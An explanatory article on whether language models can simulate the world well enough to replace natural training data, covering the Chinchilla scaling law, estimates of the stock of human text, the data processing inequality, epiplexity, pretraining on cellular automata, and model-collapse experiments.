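# Can language models simulate the world well enough to replace real training data?

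## The shortage of training data and the idea of simulating more

Synthetic data is training data that a model or other computer program produces. Large language models at first learned almost entirely from natural data, which people write or instruments record, and most of it was text from the public web. Developers now add large amounts of synthetic text, mainly because computing power for training is growing faster than the supply of human writing. A model trained on synthetic text learns the generator's mistakes as well as its knowledge of the world, so how far synthetic data can replace natural data depends on how much of the world a language model can simulate correctly.

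### How a language model learns from text

Language models read and write in tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of one. Training repeats one exercise trillions of times. At each position in a text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the actual next token somewhat more probable in the future. The text supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a document as a dataset in which each token is a label for the context before it. Four of the team's six models processed about 22 trillion tokens, in 1.1 million steps of some 20 million tokens each.

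A model's loss measures how badly it predicts held-out text, which is text its developers kept out of training. They compute it by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, so lower is better. More data lowers the loss because so much of language is rare. Common grammar appears on every page, but a given surname or software function may appear only once in millions of pages, and two passages are too few to separate what is typical of it from what is accidental. More text supplies more examples, but each addition helps less than the one before because the patterns still to learn are rarer.

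A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the standard one in 2022, and it usually goes by the name of their model, Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of fresh tokens, meaning tokens of natural data that the model has not yet trained on. D counts each token once, however often the model trains on it. Our World in Data (2026) compares this to a student of birds who reviews the same 100 photographs many times and still has a training set of 100. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because no one can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size. A sets its scale, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls as N grows. B and β do the same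 for the penalty for limited data.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the constants on models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and obtained E = 1.35, A = 205, B = 16,597, α = 0.283 and β = 0.435. For a model of 600 million parameters the formula gives these values:

| Fresh tokens (D) | E | Model term, A/N^α | Data term, B/D^β | Loss |
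|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 1.35 | 0.672 | 0.685 | 2.71 |
| 24 billion | 1.35 | 0.672 | 0.507 | 2.53 |
| unlimited | 1.35 | 0.672 | 0 | 2.02 |

Doubling the data lowers the loss from about 2.71 to 2.53, which raises the model's geometric-mean probability for the correct token from about one in 15 to one in 12.5. Each doubling removes 26% of the remaining data term. The constants have wide margins of error (the 95% interval for B runs from about 7,700 to 34,500) and come from small models trained on one corpus, so they are a better guide to the shape of the curve than to the loss of any large commercial model.

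If the data stays at 12 billion tokens and the model grows without limit, the second term approaches zero, the third stays at 0.685, and the loss cannot fall below about 2.03. Data-constrained scaling is the problem of getting past such a floor with more computing power when fresh natural data is limited. A developer can train on the same text again or have a language model write new versions of the documents, called rewrites. Both methods produce derived tokens. Qin and colleagues found that these are worth a smaller fraction of fresh tokens as their number grows.

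### How much text there is

The 12 billion tokens in the example amount to 20 for each parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues found to make the best use of a given amount of computing power. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, developers had earlier favoured very large models trained on comparatively little text. Under the new ratio, the demand for text grows with computing power. Training requires computing power roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a developer with four times the computing power will want twice as many of each. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing power of the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that rate, the demand for text doubles every year, faster than the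 supply of human writing grows.

In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes low-quality text and accounts for training on the same text several times. Epoch AI forecast, with 80% confidence, that the largest training sets would match this stock in size between 2026 and 2032. Silicon Canals points out that new text arrives much more slowly than training sets have grown. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the forecast, told Fortune (2024) that there was "a serious bottleneck here", since developers short of data can no longer enlarge their models efficiently.

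The projected dates depended on how developers train their models. Many "overtrain" a smaller model, giving it more text than the 20-to-1 ratio prescribes, because a small model is cheaper to run once it is finished. Epoch AI projected that overtraining by a factor of five would use up the stock by 2027, and overtraining by a factor of 100 would do so by 2025. In 2022 the group had wrongly predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It then raised its estimate of the stock about fivefold, after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can serve as well as books and scientific papers, and another two- to fivefold because models can usefully train on the same data several times.

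As of late 2026, publicly described training sets are still far smaller than the estimated stock. K2-Horizon's 22 trillion tokens are typical of open projects. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a target of about 20 trillion, and *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports a training set of about 27 trillion, counting repeats and synthetic text. The last figure is under a tenth of Epoch AI's central estimate and about a quarter of its low one. The leading commercial laboratories seldom disclose their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether those laboratories have come closer to the limit.

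Yet developers have turned to synthetic data well before running out of text overall. About 10 trillion of the K2 Team's 22 trillion tokens are synthetic. The other 12 trillion or so are natural, which is fewer than the 14.8 trillion tokens in the training set of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024. The team said it wanted to add material that is scarce or absent in natural text, especially explicit reasoning. People publish solutions far more often than the steps and false starts that led to them, so the team generated worked reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems and 259 million programming tasks. Some languages are short of text too. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content and that Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. A shortage of particular kinds of text can evidently hold developers back even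 when the overall stock is large.

The web is also becoming a less reliable source of natural data. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from web crawls between 2019 and 2026, ran detectors for machine-written text on them and corrected the results for the detectors' known errors. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had generated or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years. The count includes pages that a person wrote and a model revised, so it overstates how much of the web has no human observation behind it. The share was also lower on well-connected sites, at 11.6% on the domains most central to the web's network of links and 27.5% on the least central. Some buyers avoid machine-written text by buying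 older printed books. *AI companies are buying up old books* (Toohey, 2026) reports that ISBNdb, a book-database firm, offers AI laboratories printed books from before 2022, with purchases ranging from 1,000 to a million volumes.

Meanwhile, demand has not slowed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

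### Two meanings of "simulatable"

If natural data runs short, a model might simulate more of it, but "simulate" can mean two things. In the weaker sense, a model can simulate something if it produces data about it that looks plausible. In the stronger sense, the model has to predict the particular outcome that would actually occur.

A language model can convincingly describe a sponge cake made with half the sugar, with its pale crust and dry crumb, and a thousand such descriptions would pass for real kitchen diary entries. But whether a particular cake is done after 25 minutes depends on the oven's true temperature, the thickness of the tin and the size of the eggs, and the cook finds out by baking it. A model trained on the invented diaries will learn how people write about cakes, but it will learn how to bake only to the extent that the outcomes in the diaries are right.

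Models already do very well by the weaker standard in some media. Epoch AI reported in December 2026 that US adults correctly identify AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't show whether the images depict the world accurately.

Plausible data is enough for some kinds of training. The K2 Team did not check most of its synthetic mathematics against reference answers and did not run the code that its models generated. It defends this by treating each token in a document as a label, so a solution containing "2+2=5" has one wrong label and the tokens around it are still correct. This argument is persuasive when errors are scattered and the model is meant to learn how to set out a proof or plan a program. It is weaker when the model is meant to learn the very fact that the generator gets wrong. A generator that is mistaken about how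 long a cake takes to bake will repeat the mistake across many documents, so the wrong labels will be consistent rather than scattered.

Training a system to act requires simulation in the stronger sense, because the system must learn what its actions lead to. Engineers have long used physics simulators for this, which compute outcomes from the equations of physics. A newer alternative is the language-model simulator, a language model that predicts how an environment responds to an action. Many papers call it a language world model. Researchers judge such simulators by fidelity, which is how closely the output matches what the real system does, and by transfer, which is how well something learned in the simulation works in the real environment.

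### Computing power or experience

Many researchers expect computing power to make up for the missing data. When Epoch AI forecast the shortage, it also expected that developers would invest far more in synthetic data, other kinds of data such as images, and methods that learn more from each token as text grew scarce, and that these efforts would succeed. It noted that synthetic data had by then reliably helped only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, think developers may overcome the shortage "relatively smoothly" by training models on data from the models' own interactions, in simulation and in the real world.

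Some early, small-scale evidence supports this optimism. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that, in some settings, models of up to 2 billion parameters trained on generated text outscored models trained on additional natural text. But repeating data has diminishing returns, which *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) treats as an established finding. Information theory also implies that rewriting a document cannot add facts that neither the document nor the rewriting model contains.

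David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that progress needs a different source of data. Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act and rewarding good results. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they write that the knowledge to be had from human data in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit", and that new theorems and technologies are by definition missing from it. They think synthetic data from a fixed procedure does not solve this, because a learner that keeps improving will soon outgrow it. The data has to improve with the learner, and it will if the learner generates it by interacting with an environment.

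Their chief example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof-checking program, which is a type of verifier (a program or procedure that checks whether an answer is correct). For everyday matters they propose "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. For example, a person would eat a cake and report how it tasted, whereas today an expert would often rate the recipe without anyone baking it. They also argue that a system trained on human reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and that people moved past such explanations by testing their ideas against the world. Without such testing, they write, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

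The two positions are closer than they sound. AlphaProof's environment is a program, so it can generate experience using only computing power, and people who believe in scaling computing power can also count it as a success for their approach. Silver and Sutton also concede that earlier systems which mastered games in simulation did not go on to solve open-ended problems in the real world. The two sides still disagree about environments that nobody has written as a program, such as a kitchen or a patient's body, where each trial takes time and money. Silver and Sutton want agents to have a world model for these environments too, for instance to predict how someone's sleep would change after a piece of health advice. But they want the agent to keep correcting that model against what actually happens, so that its predictions supplement real experience without replacing it.

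## What information theory allows

The argument that a model needs contact with the world also has a mathematical form, based on information theory, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. This version seems to rule out any gain from synthetic data. The theorem behind it is correct, but it doesn't account for the limited computing power of real learners.

### The data processing inequality

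Suppose that W is some feature of the world, X is the data people have collected about it, and Y is synthetic data that a program produces from X. The mutual information I(X;W) is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about W. It is zero if the two are unrelated. The data processing inequality is

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

Nothing a program computes from the data can contain more information about the world than the data do. This is true however complex the program is, and even if it uses random numbers, as long as they have no connection with W.

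The proof is short. There are two ways to divide up the information that X and Y together carry about W:

I(X,Y;W) = I(X;W) + I(Y;W|X) = I(Y;W) + I(X;W|Y)

The term I(Y;W|X) is the information Y adds about W once X is known. It is zero because the program produced Y from X alone. So I(Y;W) equals I(X;W) minus I(X;W|Y). Since I(X;W|Y) can't be negative, I(Y;W) can't exceed I(X;W).

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the inequality to a model that trains on its own output. Such a model's information about the world can't increase from one round to the next. In practice it usually falls, because each round takes a finite sample and fits it imperfectly, and rare cases drop out over the generations. They saw a related decline in a language model that judged whether other models' responses met requirements it had to infer from the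 conversation. Each round of training used the judge's own earlier verdicts. Although the responses stayed the same, the judge accepted fewer of them in every round and eventually rejected nearly all.

Repeated measurements illustrate the inequality. A laboratory weighs a metal sample 100 times on a balance whose random error has a standard deviation of 1 milligram, so the average of the readings has a standard error of 1/√100 = 0.1 mg. The average is 50.08 mg, and the true mass is 50.00 mg. An analyst then fits a normal distribution to the readings, centred on 50.08, and generates a million more readings from it. Their average will lie within a few thousandths of a milligram of 50.08, about as far from the true mass as before. Its standard error as an estimate of the true mass is √(0.1² + 0.001²), which is still 0.1 mg to four decimal places. Someone who mistook the generated readings for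 real ones would calculate a standard error of 0.001 mg, when the actual error is 80 times that. Generating more readings doesn't help, because they all share the error of the original average.

Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026) prove the general result in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*. Their proof uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the data depends on an unknown constant θ. For the 100 readings it is 100, and the standard error is one over its square root, or 0.1. The joint probability of real readings X and generated readings S is p(X|θ) × p(S|X). Since θ appears only in p(X|θ), the generated readings add no Fisher information for anyone who has X. Statisticians have long accepted that drawing more bootstrap samples, which are resampled from existing data to gauge an estimate's error, does not make the original estimate more accurate.

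The result allows two kinds of gain. A generator trained on other data can add information, up to the amount in its training sample. For instance, a language model's rewrite of a chemistry page may include facts from other chemistry pages. Synthetic data can also carry its designer's knowledge. A programmer who adds rotated copies of photographs to a training set builds in the assumption that a cat on its side is still a cat. Dale and colleagues consider this a legitimate way to give a model prior knowledge, but the assumption needs its own justification.

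### What a learner with limited computing power can gain

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that the classical theory implies the chess program AlphaZero learned almost nothing, since all its data came from a short set of rules. They attribute this to the theory's assumption of an observer with unlimited computing power, who gains nothing from being given the result of a calculation. An observer with limited computing power can gain a great deal from it. For example, the product of two large prime numbers determines the primes completely, so in the classical sense no information is missing, but recovering the primes takes vastly more work than multiplying them.

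The same is true of mathematics as a whole, as Suhas Kotha points out in the blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*. A short program could list every theorem that has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, by trying all possible strings of characters and keeping those that pass the check. If running time doesn't count, all of that mathematics contains about as much information as the short program. But finding a proof of 100 characters, in an alphabet of 100 symbols, could mean searching through 10²⁰⁰ strings, so nobody could learn mathematics this way.

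Finzi and colleagues therefore define information relative to a time limit, T. Imagine sending a dataset X to someone in as few bits as possible. The message starts with a program P that assigns a probability to every possible dataset, and then adds the details that single out the actual one. If P gave the actual dataset probability p, the details take log₂(1/p) bits. A better program leaves fewer details to send but is longer itself. Among all programs that run within the time limit, let P* be the one that makes the expected message shortest:

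P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and E is the average over the datasets that could have occurred. The length of P* is the data's epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), S_T(X). The expected length of the details, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner with this much computing power can extract from the data, and time-bounded entropy measures how much still looks random to that learner.

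A string that alternates 0 and 1 a million times has hardly any entropy or epiplexity. A million coin flips have a million bits of entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes fair coins completely. A good pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that looks just like coin flips to any learner without enough compute to search for the seed, even though the sequence's classical entropy is only that of the seed. So in the time-bounded sense, a deterministic program can create information, although here the information is all noise.

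Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate epiplexity from the loss curve, which shows how the loss falls during training. Suppose that a model starts at a loss of 10 bits per token and finishes at 4. At the point where the loss is 7, each token costs 3 bits more than it will cost the finished model, and those 3 bits reflect structure still to be learned. The sum of this excess over the whole run is the area between the loss curve and the final loss:

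S ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/P_i(z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(z_i)]

P_i is the model just before it trains on token z_i, and P_M is the finished model. The area is zero on pure noise, because the loss never falls, and small on a trivial pattern, because the loss falls at once. It is large only when the loss declines steadily over a long period.

This estimate is crude because it subtracts one upper bound from another, which doesn't yield a bound on the difference, and it doesn't establish that the program would run within the time limit. For most of their experiments, Finzi and colleagues use a stricter method. They train a "student" model on text sampled from a "teacher" model and count the bits needed to transmit the samples. The stricter method takes 2 to 10 times as long and usually gives a figure several times smaller, but the two methods tend to rank datasets in the same order.

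For text that follows the Chinchilla scaling law, the area has a simple formula. A model of unlimited size has a loss of E + B/u^β after u fresh tokens, so the area after D tokens is

β/(1 − β) × B × D^(1−β)

With the original Chinchilla constants for language (β = 0.285 and B about 411), a trillion tokens contain about 90 billion bits of learnable structure, or 11 gigabytes. That is about 3% of the information in the text. More computing power can't raise the figure, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited model. Doubling the amount of text would raise it by 64%.

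### Training on cellular automata

If computation can create learnable structure, some purely artificial data should be worth training on. Finzi and colleagues looked for such data in elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells, all either 0 or 1, that update at once. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. These three values can combine in eight ways, and a rule sets the next value for each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, numbered from 0 to 255. The researchers trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row 48 steps after the state they were given. They then estimated the information in 100 million tokens of these later states.

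Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so 48 steps only shift the row 48 places. The models learned this quickly, and the data had little epiplexity or entropy. Under rule 30, the row becomes so disordered that the loss did not fall. The data had maximum entropy and no epiplexity. Under rule 54, patterns form, travel along the row and collide in partly predictable ways. The loss fell slowly and kept falling with more computing power, and the data had high epiplexity and moderate entropy. The three generating programs differ only in a table of eight entries and need the same computing power to run. The quantity of synthetic data, or the computing power used to make it, is therefore a poor guide to how much a model can learn from it.

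Finzi and colleagues emphasise that high epiplexity does not guarantee that data will be useful for a given task. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model absorbs, whatever that structure is about. They trained models on records of chess games, with either the moves or the final position written first. Putting the position first forces a model to work out how the game got there, and it gave higher epiplexity. After further training, the position-first models were clearly better at judging which side had the advantage, but no better at chess puzzles.

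Weak evidence from ordinary text supports the same conclusion. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained a separate small model on each of five collections, including Wikipedia and computer code. Epiplexity correlated strongly with the models' average score on seven tests (r = 0.88), but with only five data points the result is borderline (p = 0.05). They also used predicted epiplexity to choose training text for a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The model averaged 43.3% on ten tests, compared with 42.2% without selection and 42.8% with an established selection method.

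A more direct test is to train a language model on automata and see whether it then learns human language better. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, using a 12 × 12 grid whose cells each have one of 10 states. A small neural network with random, fixed parameters updates each cell based on its state and those of its eight neighbours, and each training sequence uses a different network. They discarded sequences that a standard compression program could shrink to half their size or less, since these were too regular. They turned each 2 × 2 block of cells into one of 10,000 tokens, so a sequence of 2,048 tokens covers roughly 50 successive grids. To predict the next grid, a model has to infer the hidden rule from earlier grids.

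The researchers trained models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters on 164 million of these tokens, then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. They measured perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric-mean probability that a model gives the correct token, so lower is better. The early training on automata lowered perplexity by 4–6% in most comparisons. The largest model reached the same loss as a model without this early training 1.6 times as fast, after about 61 billion tokens instead of 98 billion. Early training on automata even gave 5% lower perplexity than early training on 1.6 billion tokens of educational web text. Lee and colleagues suggest that a new model learns mostly shallow, local patterns from text, whereas it can't predict an automaton without finding and applying the rule. The models trained on automata had 22 times as many components that find earlier occurrences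 of the current token as randomly initialised models had.

The benefits were smaller and less consistent when the models had to solve problems. With 32 attempts per problem, the share of school mathematics problems solved rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. A general reasoning test showed a larger gain, from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts, and a programming test showed no significant gain. Code gained most from fairly regular automata, while web text gained most from more complex ones. When cells had only two states, the benefit kept growing with more tokens, but when they had 10 or 15, it peaked at an intermediate number of tokens.

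It is uncertain whether such a head start lasts. In *PRECOCIAL*, Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program that generates abstract symbol sequences, and kept a new version only if it improved a tiny network's later performance on real data. The best programs beat those written by hand. After 10,000 steps of training on text, a network first trained on their sequences reached a perplexity of 5.28 on encyclopedia articles, compared with 5.60 for a network that had no synthetic training. But the programs' lead over other starting points shrank from 0.78–1.55 after 2,000 steps to 0.06–0.14 after 20,000, and on one of two collections of code they gave no advantage over starting from scratch. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, which used far larger models, the advantage in speed grew throughout training. In both cases, everything the models learned about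 words, people and places came from natural data, because the artificial sequences contain no such information.

### Recorded, computable and unmeasured facts

The inequality and the reply to it apply to different kinds of facts. Some facts are already recorded, in the training data or in the data behind the generator. Synthetic data can restate and combine these facts, which may help a model learn more of them, but it can't go beyond the record. Other facts are computable, meaning they follow from known rules even if nobody has written them down. A program can produce these as long as it has computing power, and a model that could not have done the calculation gains from them. The remaining facts are unmeasured, and only observation can supply them because neither the record nor the rules determine them.

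Tides give an example of each. The height of yesterday's high tide in a harbour with a gauge is a recorded fact. The time of a high tide there ten years from now is computable to a good approximation, because astronomers can calculate the motions of the Moon and Sun, and the gauge's record shows how the harbour responds to them. No one has measured that response in a remote bay with no gauge or seabed survey. A language model could write a plausible tide table for the bay, but the table would not help a sailor predict the true times.

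Li and colleagues express the need for observation by adding an outside signal, S, to the bound. If W is again the feature of the world, D the data and Z the trained model, then

I(W;Z) ≤ I(W;D) + I(W;S|D)

The last term is the information about the world that the signal adds to the data. Their examples of such signals include proof checkers, software tests, environments and fixed written standards. A standard must stay fixed because a judge that changes with the model, like the one that came to reject nearly everything, is no longer an outside signal.

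This formula treats proof checkers and measuring instruments as the same kind of source, which Finzi and colleagues correct. If the training data already include the rules of logic, someone with unlimited computing power could work out every verdict of a proof checker in advance. Strictly, the checker's signal therefore adds no information, and its value lies in the computation it performs. But no amount of reasoning from existing data could supply the reading of a tide gauge that nobody has installed. A developer can get more verdicts with computing power alone, but someone has to go to the bay to get more readings.

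Many practical questions require both computation and measurement. Physicists know the equations for how heat spreads through a cake, so they can compute its baking time after measuring the oven and the tin. Without those measurements, a simulation can only show how the baking time would vary with different ovens and tins.

### Chaos and the cost of computing

Known rules and a measured starting point are still not enough to predict far ahead if a system is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. The standard example is the Lorenz system, three equations for simplified convection in the air. Its Lyapunov time is the interval in which an error in the starting state grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7, so a prediction loses 1.44 bits of the original measurement's precision in each interval.

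Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict the state of this system 30 Lyapunov times ahead from a starting state given to 10 bits of precision. Over that span a small error would grow about ten-trillionfold if nothing limited it, and 10 bits of precision are lost after about seven Lyapunov times. As expected, a model that received the starting state did no better than one that did not. Yet the model learned a reasonable approximation of how often the system visits each region of its range, a distribution shaped like a butterfly. It could generate realistic states in roughly the right proportions but could not predict which one would follow from a given start. Similarly, a climate model can give the likely range of July temperatures in a city but not the temperature on a particular afternoon two years ahead.

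Faster computers do little to extend how far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted, because predicting ten Lyapunov times further requires a starting measurement 22,000 times as precise. At long range, the known rules are enough to compute the statistics, but the outcome of an individual case is in effect an unmeasured fact. Data from such a simulator can therefore teach a model what to expect on average, but not the correct outcome of a particular real case.

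The computing power required is a separate obstacle, even for systems that are not chaotic. In another experiment with rule 30, Finzi and colleagues hid some cells of a 32-cell row from the model and asked for the state four steps later. The computing power needed to reach the lowest possible loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if the model had to try every combination. They hid at most five cells, which leaves 32 combinations. Real situations have many such hidden conditions, and fifty hidden cells would leave about 10¹⁵ combinations.

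When exact simulation takes too much computing power, a learner can look for shortcuts. Finzi and colleagues compared two ways of predicting rule 54 over 64 steps. Some models gave the final state directly, while others wrote out intermediate states every four steps. With limited computing power, the direct method worked better, and its epiplexity at first rose as the models grew, probably because they were learning to recognise more of the travelling patterns and their collisions. Past a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step method suddenly became better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the model had found the simple underlying rule and now had enough computing power to run it.

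Finzi and colleagues accept that the basic laws of physics might in principle generate all natural data, but they expect the computation to be too large for any learner that could physically exist. Chemists already face this problem. They know the quantum equations that govern a reaction, but the computation needed to solve them exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons, so they rely on approximations and tables of measured properties. Many of these shortcuts came from experiments, so a field can know its basic rules and still need real data.

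## What happens when models train on their own output

According to the data processing inequality, a model can't gain information about the world by training on its own output, but the inequality doesn't determine how much the model loses or how fast. Model collapse is the decline that can follow when each model in a series trains on data generated by the previous one. Some experiments have produced severe collapse and others none, mainly because they differ in whether they keep the natural data and in how they define collapse.

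### How rare cases disappear

Suppose that one in 1,000 entries in a collection of kitchen diaries describes a cake made with rye flour. A model learns this rate exactly and generates 1,000 new entries, and the next model is trained only on those. On average one entry will mention rye, but the chance that none does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case the next model has no examples of rye cakes to learn from. If three entries mention rye, it will learn a rate three times too high. The share drifts up and down over the generations, but once it reaches zero it stays there.

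Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that this process eventually eliminates every possibility but one. Each possibility's chance of surviving equals its original share, so rye has one chance in 1,000. They call the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety. Finite samples are the main cause, but errors can also arise because a model is too simple for the data, as when a single bell curve has to fit two peaks, or because training fails to find the best fit that the model allows. All of these errors become part of the data used to train the next model.

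*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) reports that the number of generations before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. Total collapse takes much longer. In *Position* (2025), a critical review of the field, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues calculate that the time to total collapse grows with the size of the dataset multiplied by its entropy. With as much text as the web holds, developers could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse. A large corpus therefore protects against total collapse, but not against the early loss of a fact it mentions only three times.

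### The Gaussian example

Numerical data that follow a normal, or Gaussian, distribution also lose their extremes. Take the 100 readings from the laboratory balance again, with their standard deviation of 1 milligram. This time the analyst generates only 100 new readings from the fitted distribution, discards the old ones and repeats the process. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the distribution that makes the data most probable. It sets the variance to the average squared distance of the readings from their own mean. Readings lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so for n readings the expected result is slightly too small:

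E[σ²ₜ₊₁] = (1 − 1/n) σ²ₜ

With n = 100, each generation loses 1% of the variance on average. After 100 generations 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, remains, which gives a standard deviation of 0.6 mg. At first about one reading in 370 fell 3 mg or more from the centre, but now only one in 1.4 million does. The centre also drifts, because each new mean misses the last by a random amount. After 100 generations it typically lies 0.8 mg from the true mass, compared with 0.1 mg after the first fit.

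Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the expected variance, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still falls to zero with probability 1. Errors multiply from one generation to the next, so a gain of 10% followed by a loss of 10% leaves 99% of the original variance. With n = 100, a typical run keeps only about 36% of its variance after 100 generations, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average from falling. Larger samples slow the decline proportionally, so the same loss would take about a million generations with a million readings per generation.

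### The experiments that raised the alarm

Shumailov and colleagues described collapse in language models in a 2023 preprint, *The Curse of Recursion*, and *Nature* published a revised version in 2024. They started with OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34. They then divided the training text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next model on that output. They continued for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

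Without any of the original text, the models lost 20 to 28 points of perplexity. Models that trained for twice as long, with a random 10% of the original text mixed in at every generation, got only slightly worse.

In the best-known example, the prompt was a passage about medieval church towers. The first model continued with a muddled paragraph on church architecture, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Black-tailed and white-tailed jackrabbits exist, but the blue-tailed and red-tailed ones in the list do not. The statistics also showed later models losing rare facts and adding invented ones. These models produced more of the sequences to which the original model assigned the highest probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced.

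The models generated text by beam search, which made collapse more likely because it looks for the most probable continuation and so leaves out more rare cases than random sampling would. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that in the 2023 version perplexity rose at first, then fell back and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Whether that counts as collapse depends on the definition, and they found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some researchers require the error to grow without limit, while others count any increase, a loss of rare cases or the appearance of invented data.

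### Keeping the natural data

In most of the early experiments, each generation's data replaced the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that old web data remains available when a new model comes out. They compared replacing data with accumulating it, using TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these stories, so even the "real" data was synthetic.

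A model with 9 million parameters had a loss of 1.82 after training on the original stories. When each generation trained only on the previous model's stories, the loss rose to 2.39 by the fourth generation and 2.91 by the tenth. When each generation trained on the original stories and those of every earlier model, the loss fell to 1.74 by the fourth. Larger models of up to 126 million parameters followed the same pattern. When the models strongly favoured likely words in generating stories, the loss reached 9.85 by the tenth generation if each new set of stories replaced the last, but was 1.75 in the fourth if each set was added to the earlier ones.

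The improvement from 1.82 to 1.74 probably came from longer training, because the accumulated sets were larger. Another comparison supports this. One pass over a fifth of the stories gave a loss of 2.56. Adding three generations of synthetic stories lowered it to 2.28, but three passes over the original stories lowered it to 1.99. Accumulation prevented collapse, but adding synthetic stories helped less than repeating the originals.

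Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved that the error stays bounded in linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns its weights from T natural examples. It then generates T new answers for the same inputs, with fresh random noise, and the next model trains on both batches. Because the inputs are identical, fitting all the batches together gives the average of the weights that each batch would give separately. After n batches the weights are wₙ. The next batch would give wₙ + e, where e is the error from its noise, so the new average is

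wₙ₊₁ = (n·wₙ + wₙ + e)/(n + 1) = wₙ + e/(n + 1)

The second batch moves the weights by half its error, the third by a third, and so on. The test error depends on the squares of these shifts, so its expected value is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

Here σ² is the noise variance. The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, so the error never rises more than 64.5% above the first model's. If each new batch replaces the old one, the errors add up in full and n replaces the sum. The table compares several cases, with the first model's error set to 1.

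| Training data | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only | 10 | 100 |
| Latest model's output only, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Natural batch plus every synthetic batch | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| The same total amount, all natural | about 0.1 | about 0.01 |

The last row assumes that T is much larger than d. It shows that accumulation limits the damage, but only new natural data reduces the error.

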